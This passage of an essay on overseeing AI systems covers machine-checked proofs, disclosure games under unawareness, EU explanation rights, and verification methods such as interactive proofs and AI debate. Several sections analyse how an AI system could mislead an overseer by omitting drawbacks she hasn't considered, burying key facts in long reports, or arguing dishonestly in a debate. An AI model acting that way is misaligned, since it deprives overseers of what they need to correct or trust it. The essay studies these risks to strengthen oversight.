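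Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded how far the checks had got by 22:05 UTC on the day of the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| List the axioms the theorems depend on | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Lean's kernel, file by file | Accepted every file |
| nanoda, an independent checker | Accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
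| con-leche | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, another checker | Accepted every file, five of them only after a rerun with a higher limit on steps |
| Lean's kernel, on the whole exported proof | Still running |

The list of axioms matters because Lean accepts axioms without proof, so an author could cheat by adding the desired conclusion as one. Sutherland also ran older copies of con-leche and a related checker, but they stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because they did not support one construction in it.

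Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool built on the same family of models that helped write the proof. This would be a serious weakness if their reports were the only evidence, but Sutherland published the exported proof and the commands, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the con-leche check in under four minutes.

Nobody had to follow Alpöge's proof to accept it, but a proof written for people can be harder to judge. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, a human-written attempt to prove the same hypothesis. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Readers have to follow Masullo's argument to decide whether those problems are fatal.

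### What people still had to understand

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but people have to decide whether that theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines of statement in the release, or 24 with the list of axioms. These also cover a generalisation of the hypothesis to related functions. The line for the zeta function amounts to:

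If a complex number s satisfies ζ(s) = 0 and is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then its real part is ½.

Without the clause about negative even numbers, the statement would be false, since ζ(−2) = 0. The clause about 1 excludes a point where the zeta function has no value. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. Loeffler's first version left this clause out, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the construction had given 0 at 1, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. A reader can get through 24 lines in four minutes, but needs to know a good deal about Lean to notice a problem like this.

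Some statements are too long to check easily. Buzzard's example is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem says that every finite simple group appears on a certain list, and the company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of it. The definitions its statement relies on take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. It is reasonable evidence that no group is missing from the list, because leaving one off would make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. But an error that made the list too inclusive could go unnoticed, because it would make the theorem easier to prove.

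People also need reasons to trust the checkers. In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) warn of a regress, since a checker depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor, and each of these may be faulty. In 1994, for example, a flaw in Intel's Pentium chip caused errors in arithmetic. Running different checkers on different machines does not end the regress, but a fault would then matter only if it caused all of them to make the same error. I find that more reassuring than the approval of two or three referees who may be tired.

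Mathematicians can pass the test with the checkers, which let them tell whether a proof works without understanding its argument. If someone altered a step so that the proof no longer worked, the checkers would reject it, however similar it looked. The verdict therefore depends on whether the proof is valid, and nobody has to take Claude's word that it is.

### Whether a proof must be surveyable

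Philosophers were arguing about unreadable proofs long before this proof. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that a proof must be surveyable. According to *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026), he meant that people must be able to recognise and reproduce it, however long it is. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ challenged this idea. They reduced the problem to 1,936 configurations, too many to check by hand, and had a computer check them.

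In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this result as a theorem requires changing what we mean by "proof", because part of the evidence is a computer experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon so much that they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, and that the difference was that we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

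Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to find out whether it is one, but that being surveyable is not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, a computer is a new way of checking. Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that we can even know a theorem a priori (without relying on observation for justification) from a computer's output. He held that we are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true unless we have reason to doubt it. That exception limits the argument's use to an overseer, whose job exists because people have reason to doubt the system. The case for accepting Alpöge's proof does not require this kind of trust in Claude.

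Programmers have since produced a formal proof of the four-colour theorem, which addresses the worry about faulty code but does not make the argument any easier to survey. The Riemann proof has revived the complaint that such arguments cannot be surveyed. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, so that readers have reasons to accept it that do not depend on testimony. In principle, they can check such a proof themselves. De Toffoli and Duede concede that in practice mathematicians trust one another's results outside their own fields. Someone who runs con-leche herself relies on a program she has probably not read, but she may still rely on others less than someone who cites a theorem from an unfamiliar field.

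In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, asks that solutions be not only verified but also clearly explained, digested by other mathematicians and eventually built into the standard theory of the field. Three months before Alpöge's release, he warned that a major result might soon have a verified proof that nobody understood well enough to explain. He would regard such a proof as incomplete. He also thinks polished AI prose might not solve the problem, because human authors leave signs of struggle that show readers which steps are difficult.

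Goldreich's *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians* distinguishes between using a proof to convince us that a claim is true and using it to understand why. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement. Nobody minds getting the decimal expansion of √5 from a computer, because we only want to use the number. Mathematicians want to understand their theorems, so Alpöge's code leaves most of their work undone. The engineer needs to know whether the schedule will restore power, but she doesn't need to know why. The unintelligibility of a checked proof is therefore a much weaker objection to machine checking in oversight than in mathematics.

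Others expect people to understand these proofs eventually. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks extracting the ideas from the Riemann proof will take years. Yu and Jia describe an "accelerationist" view that such a delay is normal, since mathematicians used calculus for over a century before making it rigorous. Yu and Jia themselves feared that machine proofs would be hard to compress, but Sernau and colleagues made the Riemann proof more than 200 times shorter in five days.

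Shortening a proof is only part of explaining it. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of several AI systems, which reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other claims and does not yet prove any of them outright. A proof's style may also make it hard to understand. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. The AI proofs' citations were nearly twice as similar to one another as to those in the human proofs, and AI and human proofs were more likely to differ on propositions with more complex proofs.

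### Why a grid schedule is harder to check

The engineer's 40,000-step schedule is far shorter than Alpöge's proof, and a machine can check much of it. But mathematicians could rely on machine checking because they had a specification, an exact statement of what the proof had to achieve. "Restore the grid" is not exact, so the engineer would have to say which substations need power, by when and at what voltage, and how far and for how long a line may exceed its rated load.

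Mathematicians also understood their specification and agreed that it said what they wanted. Some mistakes in it would have shown up on their own. If they had forgotten to exclude the negative even numbers, for instance, the statement would have been false and no valid proof could have passed. But if the engineer forgets a requirement, more schedules pass. If she listed the hospitals but did not think of the pumping station that supplies their water, a schedule that left the station without power for two days would satisfy her specification. She would have overlooked the station just as she overlooked the neighbouring grid, and the checker cannot detect the omission.

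A theorem's definitions completely specify the objects it describes, but a schedule involves physical equipment, which may not behave as a proof assumes. A machine can prove that line 7 stays within its limit if breaker 212 opens on command, but it cannot prove that the breaker will open. The mathematical model used in the proof may also omit something important, as a calculation of steady line loads would have omitted the oscillations that contributed to the Iberian blackout.

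Mathematicians also had an argument that covered all of the infinitely many numbers the Riemann hypothesis is about, so the checkers did not test them one at a time. An AI system might likewise be able to prove that a schedule withstands a whole class of line failures without anyone simulating each one. But no schedule could withstand all 10^30 combinations, because in one of them every line has failed, so the engineer still has to decide which failures the schedule should withstand.

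The properties she cares about therefore differ in how far a machine can check them:

| Property of the schedule | What a machine can check |
|---|---|
| Every step follows the switching rules | All of it, if the rules are written down |
| No line is overloaded after any step | All of it within a model of the grid, in about 40 billion operations |
| The same holds if any one of 100 lines has failed | All of it within the model, in about 4 trillion operations |
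| The listed hospitals have power within two hours | All of it, if each step has a stated duration |
| Customers use as much power as the model assumes | Only whether the schedule works across a stated range of demand |
| The breakers work and the map of the grid is current | Nothing without inspections or measurements |
| The schedule causes no serious harm that nobody listed | Nothing, because there is no statement to check |

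At a billion operations a second, the check for single-line failures would take just over an hour. An engineer with twenty minutes would need four such computers in parallel, which would be much easier to arrange than getting her to follow 40,000 steps.

A partial check may be enough to justify accepting the schedule. Suppose she is 80% sure it is sound. Of the 20% chance it is flawed, suppose 15 percentage points come from flaws her specification covers and 5 from flaws it leaves out. If the schedule passes, her confidence should rise to 80/85, or about 94%. Accepting it is then worth about 11.2, more than the 10 she gets from her own plan. If her specification covers only 5 of the 20 points, a pass raises her confidence to about 84%. Accepting is then worth only about 4.7, so she should use her own plan. The schedule passes in both cases, so she has to estimate for herself how much of the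 20% her specification covers.

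## What transparency achieves in each case

If the AI system told the engineer about the pumping station, she would have less to estimate. She would add it to her specification, and the checker would then reject any schedule that left it without power for two days. Telling her is enough when she just hasn't thought of something, but whoever knows about it may have reasons to keep quiet. With the 40,000-step schedule and the unfamiliar physical effect, she may still learn nothing she can use even if the system tells her everything.

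### Why silence is usually bad news

A classic argument in economics implies that informed parties will disclose what they know even if no law requires it. Suppose a seller knows whether the quality of a good is 1, 2 or 3. The buyer thinks the three levels are equally likely and pays a price equal to the quality he expects. The seller can prove the quality or stay silent, but she cannot lie.

If all sellers stayed silent, the buyer would pay the average, 2. A seller with quality 3 would then do better by proving it. Once the buyer expects this, he takes silence to mean quality 1 or 2 and pays a silent seller only 1.5, so a seller with quality 2 also gains by proving it. Only a seller with quality 1 then stays silent, and the buyer pays 1. Economists call this process unravelling, and it leaves the buyer knowing the quality in every case, even though the seller with quality 1 never told him.

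In *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021) prove a version for any number of quality levels. The seller can certify a range, such as "between 1 and 3", as long as it contains the true quality. A buyer who hears "exactly 3" buys the amount that suits quality 3, so a seller with quality 3 certifies exactly that. The buyer can then rule out quality 3 whenever he hears "between 1 and 3", and the same reasoning applies to the next level down. The proof requires both sides to give some weight to every possibility the reasoning has not yet eliminated. Otherwise, a buyer could hear "between 1 and 3" and assume the best.

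The engineer can apply the same reasoning to a system whose goal is to get its plan accepted. If she knows that it has inspected the connecting line and could show her the result, she can take its silence as a sign that the line is damaged.

### Why an unaware listener learns nothing from silence

She can interpret silence about the line only because she has the line in mind. Heifetz and colleagues show that unravelling can fail when a good has a second attribute that the buyer has never thought of. Li and Schipper (2025) tested this experimentally in *Disclosure under Unawareness*.

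Their good has quality 2 or 3 and a feature that comes in version a or version b. The buyer takes between one and four units, and the seller earns $4 for each. Version a makes the good better if its quality is 3 and worse if its quality is 2. A buyer who has not heard of the feature values the good as if it had version b. If he learns the quality, his best choices are:

| Good | Units if he knows about the feature | Units if he does not | Seller's gain from mentioning it |
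|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 2, version a | 1 | 2 | −$4 |
| Quality 2, version b | 2 | 2 | $0 |
| Quality 3, version b | 3 | 3 | $0 |
| Quality 3, version a | 4 | 3 | $4 |

Unravelling still reveals the quality, because the buyer is already thinking about quality. But a seller whose good has quality 2 and version a should keep quiet about the feature. The buyer then takes two units, which are worth 8 to him, when a single unit would have been worth 14. If he had known about the feature, he would have taken her silence to mean that the good had version a. Because he doesn't know about it, he doesn't notice that she has left anything out.

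The buyer might suspect that sellers in general hide things, but that suspicion would count equally against a seller with nothing to hide, who cannot prove that there are no other attributes to mention. Likewise, the engineer in the pumping station case cannot tell a system that has found no drawbacks from one that has found and omitted a drawback she hasn't thought of.

Whether the better-informed party speaks up depends on whether it would gain by doing so. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, consider a buyer who hires a contractor whose costs she cannot see. If she has not thought of some reasons why the work might be expensive, every contractor with such high costs will tell her about them, because her offers would otherwise be too low for him to accept. If she has overlooked only reasons why the work might be cheap, no contractor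 will mention them, because she would then offer less.

By the same logic, a system rewarded for restoring power quickly would mention the neighbouring grid, but one rewarded for getting its own switching schedules adopted might not. Competition can help. Heifetz and colleagues cite Schipper and Woo's model of election campaigns, in which rivalry between candidates and negative campaigning affect how much voters learn about issues they had not considered. Similarly, a second AI system that gained by exposing the first one's omissions might tell the engineer about the pumping station, if it had thought of it.

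### What happened when people played the game

Li and Schipper ran their experiment with 804 participants at the University of California, Davis, and Xi'an Jiaotong University between 2016 and 2022. Everyone first played 15 rounds in which the good had only a quality. The feature appeared in round 16. In treatment A, both players learned about it before the seller sent her message. In treatment U, only the seller learned about it, and the buyer found out only if her message mentioned it.

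The researchers focused on pairs whose good had quality 2 and version a, where the theory predicts that treatment U will prevent unravelling. They counted a result as unravelling if a suitably sceptical buyer could have worked out the truth from the seller's message and the actual buyer took one unit, the right amount. Unravelling occurred in 53% of cases in treatment A and 27% in treatment U.

The gap is in the predicted direction, but the theory does not explain it. In treatment U, about 70% of sellers mentioned the feature, not significantly fewer than the 79% in treatment A, even though silence would have earned them more in U. Most of the gap came from the buyers' choices. In treatment A, 63% of buyers took one unit, compared with 29% in treatment U. Even if everyone in that 29% had heard about the feature, at least 59% of the buyers who heard about it still chose the wrong amount. Li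 and Schipper conclude that sellers naively raised the subject and buyers then became confused.

The published significance tests overstate the evidence, because the counts behind the main comparison seem to include both members of each pair. For the American sample, Li and Schipper report a p-value of 0.026. Counting each pair once raises it to about 0.11, which is weak evidence. The difference across all samples remains clear, with a p-value of about 0.002.

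The experiment gives little reason to fear that people will routinely exploit what others have not thought of. But each seller had only one chance to do so, and might have learned to keep quiet after playing the last round many times. Buyers could not repeat that round unaware once they had heard of the feature.

The result also casts doubt on the assumption that telling someone about an option fully solves the problem. A buyer in treatment U who heard about the feature received a new table of 16 payoffs and had to use it straight away. In the models of awareness logic, he would immediately reason about it perfectly. Buyers in treatment A also first saw the table in round 16, but they probably had longer to study it while the seller chose her message.

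### Paying an expert to reveal what he has not thought of

If the expert keeps quiet because telling would cost her money, the decision maker can try to change that. Piermont (2024), in *Iterated Revelation*, describes an investor who chooses between three assets with the help of a broker. She earns more from some assets than from others. The exchange rate is equally likely to turn out favourable or unfavourable:

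| | Asset A | Asset B | Asset C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's payoff if the rate is favourable | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Investor's payoff if it is unfavourable | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Broker's payoff at either rate | 0 | 2 | 4 |

At first, the investor has thought of neither asset B nor the exchange rate. He knows that A is worth 2 to him on average and C is worth 1, so he chooses A, which earns the broker nothing. If she told him everything at once, he would choose A for a favourable rate and B for an unfavourable one. This contract would be worth 5 to him and 1 to her. She does better by mentioning only asset B. He then chooses B at either rate, which is worth 3 to him and 2 to her. She has no reason to then mention the exchange rate, because that would reduce her payoff to 1.

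In Piermont's solution, the investor promises that each agreed contract will stand unless the broker accepts a replacement. In every round, the broker reveals something new and the investor proposes a contract that uses it. If the broker accepts, the new contract replaces the old one and another round begins. If she rejects it, the old contract takes effect and the process ends. The process also ends when she has nothing more to reveal.

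| Round | Broker reveals | Investor proposes | Worth to investor | Worth to broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | A | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | Asset B | B | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | The exchange rate | C if favourable, B if unfavourable | 4 | 3 |

In round 2, the investor would prefer the contract worth 5 to him, but the broker would reject it and keep her 2. He therefore proposes the best contract that leaves her at least as well off as before. (The contract printed in the paper would give him only 2 by the paper's own payoff table, so the one here is recalculated from that table.) He finishes with 4 rather than 5 because of what she knows.

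Piermont proves that a process of this kind can achieve any result that a scheme based on voluntary disclosure can. Without the investor's promise, no scheme can guarantee that the expert will reveal everything. Needing such a promise is a serious restriction. Piermont doubts, for example, that a politician drafting a law could credibly promise a scientific adviser a veto over each new draft.

The investor does not know how much the broker still has to reveal. To do as well as possible in the worst case, he should treat each round as the last and propose the contract that is best for him now, among those she would accept. His payoff then never falls from one round to the next, because he can always propose the existing contract again. In the worst case, she has nothing more to reveal, and he already has the best contract he could have proposed.

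This guarantee assumes that he knows what each contract is worth once the broker describes it. The engineer cannot tell whether the 40,000-step schedule is worth 15 or minus 50, so she doesn't know whether it is better than her own plan. She will never propose the schedule if she proposes only plans she can value, but if she proposes it without knowing its value, her payoff may fall by 60.

Piermont also assumes that a revelation leaves the value of familiar contracts unchanged, which rules out any idea that would upset what the investor thought he understood. The pumping station is such an idea, since hearing about it makes a plan the engineer already has look worse. The scheme fits the neighbouring grid much better, because the grid is a new option whose value she can find out by telephone.

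Another difficulty arises if the engineer knows of options that the system does not. Suppose only she knows of a plan worth 1 to her and 2 to the system, and only the system knows of a plan worth 2 to her and 1 to itself. If both disclose their plans and the rules select hers, she would have done better to hide it. If the rules select the system's plan, the system would have done better to hide it. Piermont uses an example with these payoffs to show that no scheme can always get both sides to reveal everything and also use what they reveal efficiently.

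### Everything disclosed and nothing learned

Li and Schipper's instructions show that people can easily miss something in plain view. In the first sessions in China, the screen told sellers that buyers did not know about the feature. Later informal interviews suggested that sellers had overlooked this because it was in a dense paragraph. The researchers broke up the paragraph and added a reminder of the rules for messages. The share of sellers in treatment U who mentioned the feature when it hurt them then fell from 85% to 63%, although the earlier figure comes from only 13 sellers.

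A party that wants to hide something can create this difficulty on purpose. In Devanur and Fortnow's example, the defendant obeyed the letter of the court's order but buried the requested document in a stack of paper. If the stack has 500,000 pages and each takes ten seconds to check, the plaintiffs will need about 700 hours on average to find the document, unless they are given its page number.

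Honest parties can cause the same problem by reporting too much. Devanur and Fortnow point out that important appointments become hard to find in a calendar that lists every concert, lecture and football match. A system that had to report every side effect of a switching schedule might list the effect on the pumping station between two brief flickers in street lighting. Asking it to put the most serious effects first would help, if it ranks them honestly.

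Pointing the engineer to the right page would not help her if she had never studied its equations, or if the schedule's flaw came from thousands of steps acting together.

*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) tested what people do when they must tell the truth but can choose how hard it is to read. In each round, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 10 and chose a report length from 1 to 20. The computer then generated that many whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret one. The receiver saw the secret number itself if the sender chose length 1, but had to add up twenty numbers if the sender chose length 20. Receivers had 60 seconds to guess the secret number and earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guesses were high.

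By the unravelling argument, every sender with a number above 1 should send a simple report, because receivers would take a complicated one as a sign of a low number. The 294 participants played 30 rounds, switched between the two roles and saw the true number after every round. Even so, senders used short reports, of up to five numbers, less than half the time. When the secret number was 1 or 2, more than 72% chose a length of at least 15, and most of them chose the maximum. When it was 9 or 10, more than 72% chose a short report.

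The complicated reports misled receivers, who guessed too high by 1.18 on average when the secret number was 1 and by 0.94 when it was 2. Part of this is unavoidable, because nobody can guess below 1, so any mistake about a secret 1 must be too high. A few receivers also ran out of time, and the computer guessed at random for them. Without those cases, the average error for a secret 1 falls to 0.95. But senders also gained by using long reports for numbers in the middle of the range, where receivers could have erred in either direction.

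Jin and colleagues found two likely reasons. About 13% of participants were naive about the senders' motives, in that they overestimated the average number behind complicated reports. About 34% were overconfident about their arithmetic and overestimated their score on a test of similar sums. In the researchers' statistical model, naivety and overconfidence together produced guesses that were too high for the middle numbers, but naivety alone did not.

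Overconfidence can mislead even a receiver who understands the senders' motives. Suppose one long report in twenty conceals a 7, and a receiver adds up these reports correctly 80% of the time and otherwise arrives at one of the other nine numbers at random. If she gets 7, the chance that the secret number is 7 is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.021), or about 65%, but she will be certain that it is 7 if she believes she never makes mistakes.

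Repeated feedback did not correct these errors, although in earlier experiments by the same researchers it taught people to be suspicious of senders who stayed silent. Silence is easy to recognise, but someone who has added up twenty numbers may feel properly informed.

The calculations are often harder outside the laboratory. Jin and colleagues cite a study of 23,894 employees at an American firm whose health plans differed only in cost. Most employees chose a plan that was worse than another on offer, even though the firm had not hidden the better plans, and their excess spending came to 24% of their premiums.

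The engineer is worse off than these receivers in one respect. They could treat a long report as bad news because a sender with a high number could have sent a short one. If the best way to restore the grid really takes 40,000 steps, a sound schedule will be as long as a flawed one, so she can't use length to tell them apart. She can ask for a shorter plan, but a refusal is suspicious only if a good short plan exists.

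### Access and understanding in European law

A disclosure rule can require access to information, or it can require that the recipient be able to understand it. The European Union's highest court had to decide between the two in the case of a woman called CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too weak.

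The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in CK's position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand her score. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but it refused, saying the company had already told her enough.

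CK went back to court, and an expert listed what the company had to disclose to her. The list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the information. The Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how far her right extended.

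In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the CJEU said that people can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, according to a passage quoted by the website datenschutz-notizen. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

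The judgment requires an explanation that enables the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The GDPR would not normally apply to a switching schedule, which contains no personal data, but a list of 40,000 steps would not meet the same standard for an explanation.

An intelligible explanation may still leave CK unable to judge the decision. If she learns that a different address would have got her the contract, she may notice that the company has her old address. But she cannot tell from this whether an address helps predict who pays their bills. She also has to trust that the explanation describes what the company did. The formula would be harder to understand, but she or an expert could use it to recalculate her score and see whether it matched.

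Somebody therefore needs access to the formula even when the person affected needs an explanation. The judgment partly provides for this. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that considers the information a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which then balances the rights and interests on each side. An official with the formula can check the score without CK having to follow the mathematics.

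Two articles of the EU's AI Act also require understanding, but for different people. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough that the organisations using them, such as the company that runs the engineer's grid, can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply clear and comprehensible instructions. Under Article 86, if an organisation relies on a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly harms someone, that person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

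Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human made the final choice. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it excludes systems used in critical infrastructure, so a hospital that lost power because of the engineer's schedule could not use it to demand an explanation.

| Rule | Who is entitled | To what | Access or understanding | Applies from |
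|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(3) | The person the data describe | A copy of the data | Access | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The subject of an automated decision | An explanation of the procedure and principles | Understanding | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using a high-risk system | Output it can interpret, with instructions | Understanding | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law |
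| AI Act, Article 86 | A person harmed by a decision | An explanation of the system's role and the decision | Understanding | 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 has applied since the Act's general starting date, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed along with Article 13, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

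Article 13 also offers some protection against unawareness. The instructions must describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, whether or not anyone asks. An engineer who reads that the system does not account for water supplies will think of the pumping station, even if the system's output does not include it. But the provider writes the instructions before the blackout, so they can cover only the system's general weaknesses. She cannot learn from them what is wrong with tonight's schedule, or that the neighbouring grid has power to spare.

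## What explanation achieves in each case

An AI system can also explain the particular plan it is proposing tonight, which no one could have done in instructions written before the blackout. What it needs to explain depends on why the engineer cannot judge the plan. It only has to mention the neighbouring grid, because she already knows what to ask and whom to telephone, but for the plan based on an unfamiliar effect it has to teach her the physics. The AlphaZero experiment with grandmasters suggests that this can work, at least when the new idea builds on familiar ones.

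Neither kind of explanation helps with the 40,000-step schedule, where an explanation is useful only if it shortens the check.

### Drawing the route through a maze

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they make an answer easier to verify. It gives the example of a system that says a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. A person told only that a route exists must solve the maze herself or trust the system. If the system draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall.

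Explaining how a system reached its answer often does not make the answer easier to verify. In another example, a system wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer did write those words, but went on to call the film terrible. Someone checking the answer still has to read the whole review.

Fok and Weld compared 29 tasks from earlier experiments in which people made decisions with the help of a system's recommendation and an explanation. They checked whether the person and the system together did better than either did alone. They did in all five tasks where the explanation let people verify the answer. They did in only three of the other 24, and in those three the recommendation and the system's confidence were enough without an explanation. Most of the unhelpful explanations showed which features had influenced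 the system, for example when it predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. Fok and Weld devised their theory to explain these results, so the results are not an independent test of it.

On this view, an explanation for a single decision doesn't have to describe the system's real reasoning. The person can check the drawn route against the walls, so it doesn't matter how the system found the route.

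If a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall, there may still be another way out. A drawn route also cannot show that no shorter one exists, because that is a claim about every route. Similarly, one drawing or example cannot establish that no single line failure will bring down the grid, because that is a claim about every line.

### Questioning a system that may be lying

Computer scientists can also check such claims with an interactive proof, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a prover who knows more but may lie.

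For example, a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, his friend can always tell. If they are the same, she can only guess, and she would get all of 20 rounds right about once in a million attempts. So he can find out that the balls differ without seeing the difference.

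Such a test is complete if a truthful prover passes it and sound if a lying prover fails it, apart from a small chance of error. Because the verifier can also make mistakes, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If the man misremembers 5% of his swaps, a truthful friend has only a 36% chance of scoring 20 out of 20. If he requires only 16 right answers, a truthful friend passes 99.7% of the time and a guessing friend about 0.6%.

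In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can establish any claim in PSPACE, the class that typically includes claims about forced wins. His method turns the claim into equations and tests them at random points, so somebody first has to state the claim exactly. It can't settle whether a plan puts a hospital at too much risk, because that depends on human judgement.

### Following one line of play

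*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for questions that depend on human judgement. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most useful true information, and training rewards each system for winning. If the question is where to go on holiday, one system might suggest Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each system does best by raising the point most likely to change the verdict, so neither lists every advantage of both places.

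Debate could let a beginner judge the earlier claim that a chess move forces a win within 40 moves, without following all 10^59 lines created by 30 possible replies each time. One system defends the claim, the other attacks it, and they play out a single line of up to 40 exchanges. The defender has a winning answer to every reply if the claim is true, and otherwise the attacker always has a reply that avoids defeat. With perfect play on both sides, one game settles the claim. The beginner only has to check that the moves were legal and see whether the game ended in checkmate.

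An opponent trained to defeat the claim chooses the replies, so the single line is also evidence about the replies it passed over. The strength of that evidence depends on the opponent. If only one of 30 first replies would save the game, an opponent choosing at random would find it one time in 30.

In symbols, the claim is:

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … ∃x₄₀ ∀y₄₀ : H(x₁, y₁, …, x₄₀, y₄₀) = 1

Here each x is a move by the defender, each y is a reply, and H is 1 if the judge rules for the defender. The symbols ∃ and ∀ mean "there is" and "for every". A judge who sees one piece of evidence, with nobody to dispute it, can settle questions in NP. Irving and colleagues showed that the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE by watching a debate, if both sides play perfectly and the number of statements grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

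Debate can also divide up a long calculation. Suppose one system says what state the grid will be in after 40,000 steps, and a second system, the critic, disagrees. The first system then gives the grid's state after step 20,000. If its final answer is wrong, it has made a mistake in the first half or the second, and the critic says which. After 16 such halvings, they disagree about a single step. The engineer can check that step with about a million operations, instead of the 40 billion needed for the whole schedule.

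If the overseer has a simulator she trusts, she doesn't need a debate to check line loads. Debate is more useful for claims that nobody can write into a specification, such as the claim that the schedule will cause no serious harm. The critic could refute that claim by mentioning the pumping station.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a related approach, factored cognition, in which a person divides a hard task into smaller ones that each take a manageable time. Amplification trains a system on answers that a person assembles from the system's own answers to smaller questions. Both methods usually need someone who knows how to divide the question. In a debate, the two systems look for the part worth disputing. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to choose well among them.

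### What the judge and the question must be like

Debate works only if an honest system can win, the judge rules correctly on the final point, and the question can be broken into points that a person can judge. All three assumptions hold for chess but are harder to defend for other questions.

Irving and colleagues test the assumption about the judge on a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics she has never studied. One system says that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake, and the other says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They keep arguing until they disagree only about one small inference. The judge may not know what a "left adjoint" is, but if both systems agree that an object is the left adjoint of a map, and that each map has only one, she can see that no other object is the left adjoint of that map. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy,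 since words the judge doesn't understand could conceal a flaw. They say that only experiments can show how well people judge such inferences.

A judge may also reject a true premise that both systems accept, because it conflicts with her beliefs. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, or avoiding topics that people judge badly. They would also reward a system for admitting that it doesn't know, provided it can defend that admission against its opponent. If a system honestly says that a question is too hard to settle, the engineer loses at most 5, the amount she loses by rejecting a sound plan.

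Some questions are hard to split into parts that a judge can check separately. Suppose demand for electricity varies at random, and a system presents 1,000 moments at which demand is in the lower half of its normal range. A judge who examines one moment will find nothing wrong, but if the moments are independent, the chance that all 1,000 would fall in the lower half is about 1 in 10^301. The critic could present another plausible sequence in which the schedule fails, but Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest critic could use the same tactic against a fair sample, and they leave the problem open.

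Debate also fails if it ends in a fact the judge cannot observe. In Irving and colleagues' example, two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. A debate about the engineer's third plan would soon reach the question of whether the new physical effect exists, and somebody would have to run an experiment to find out.

### Flaws that neither side can find

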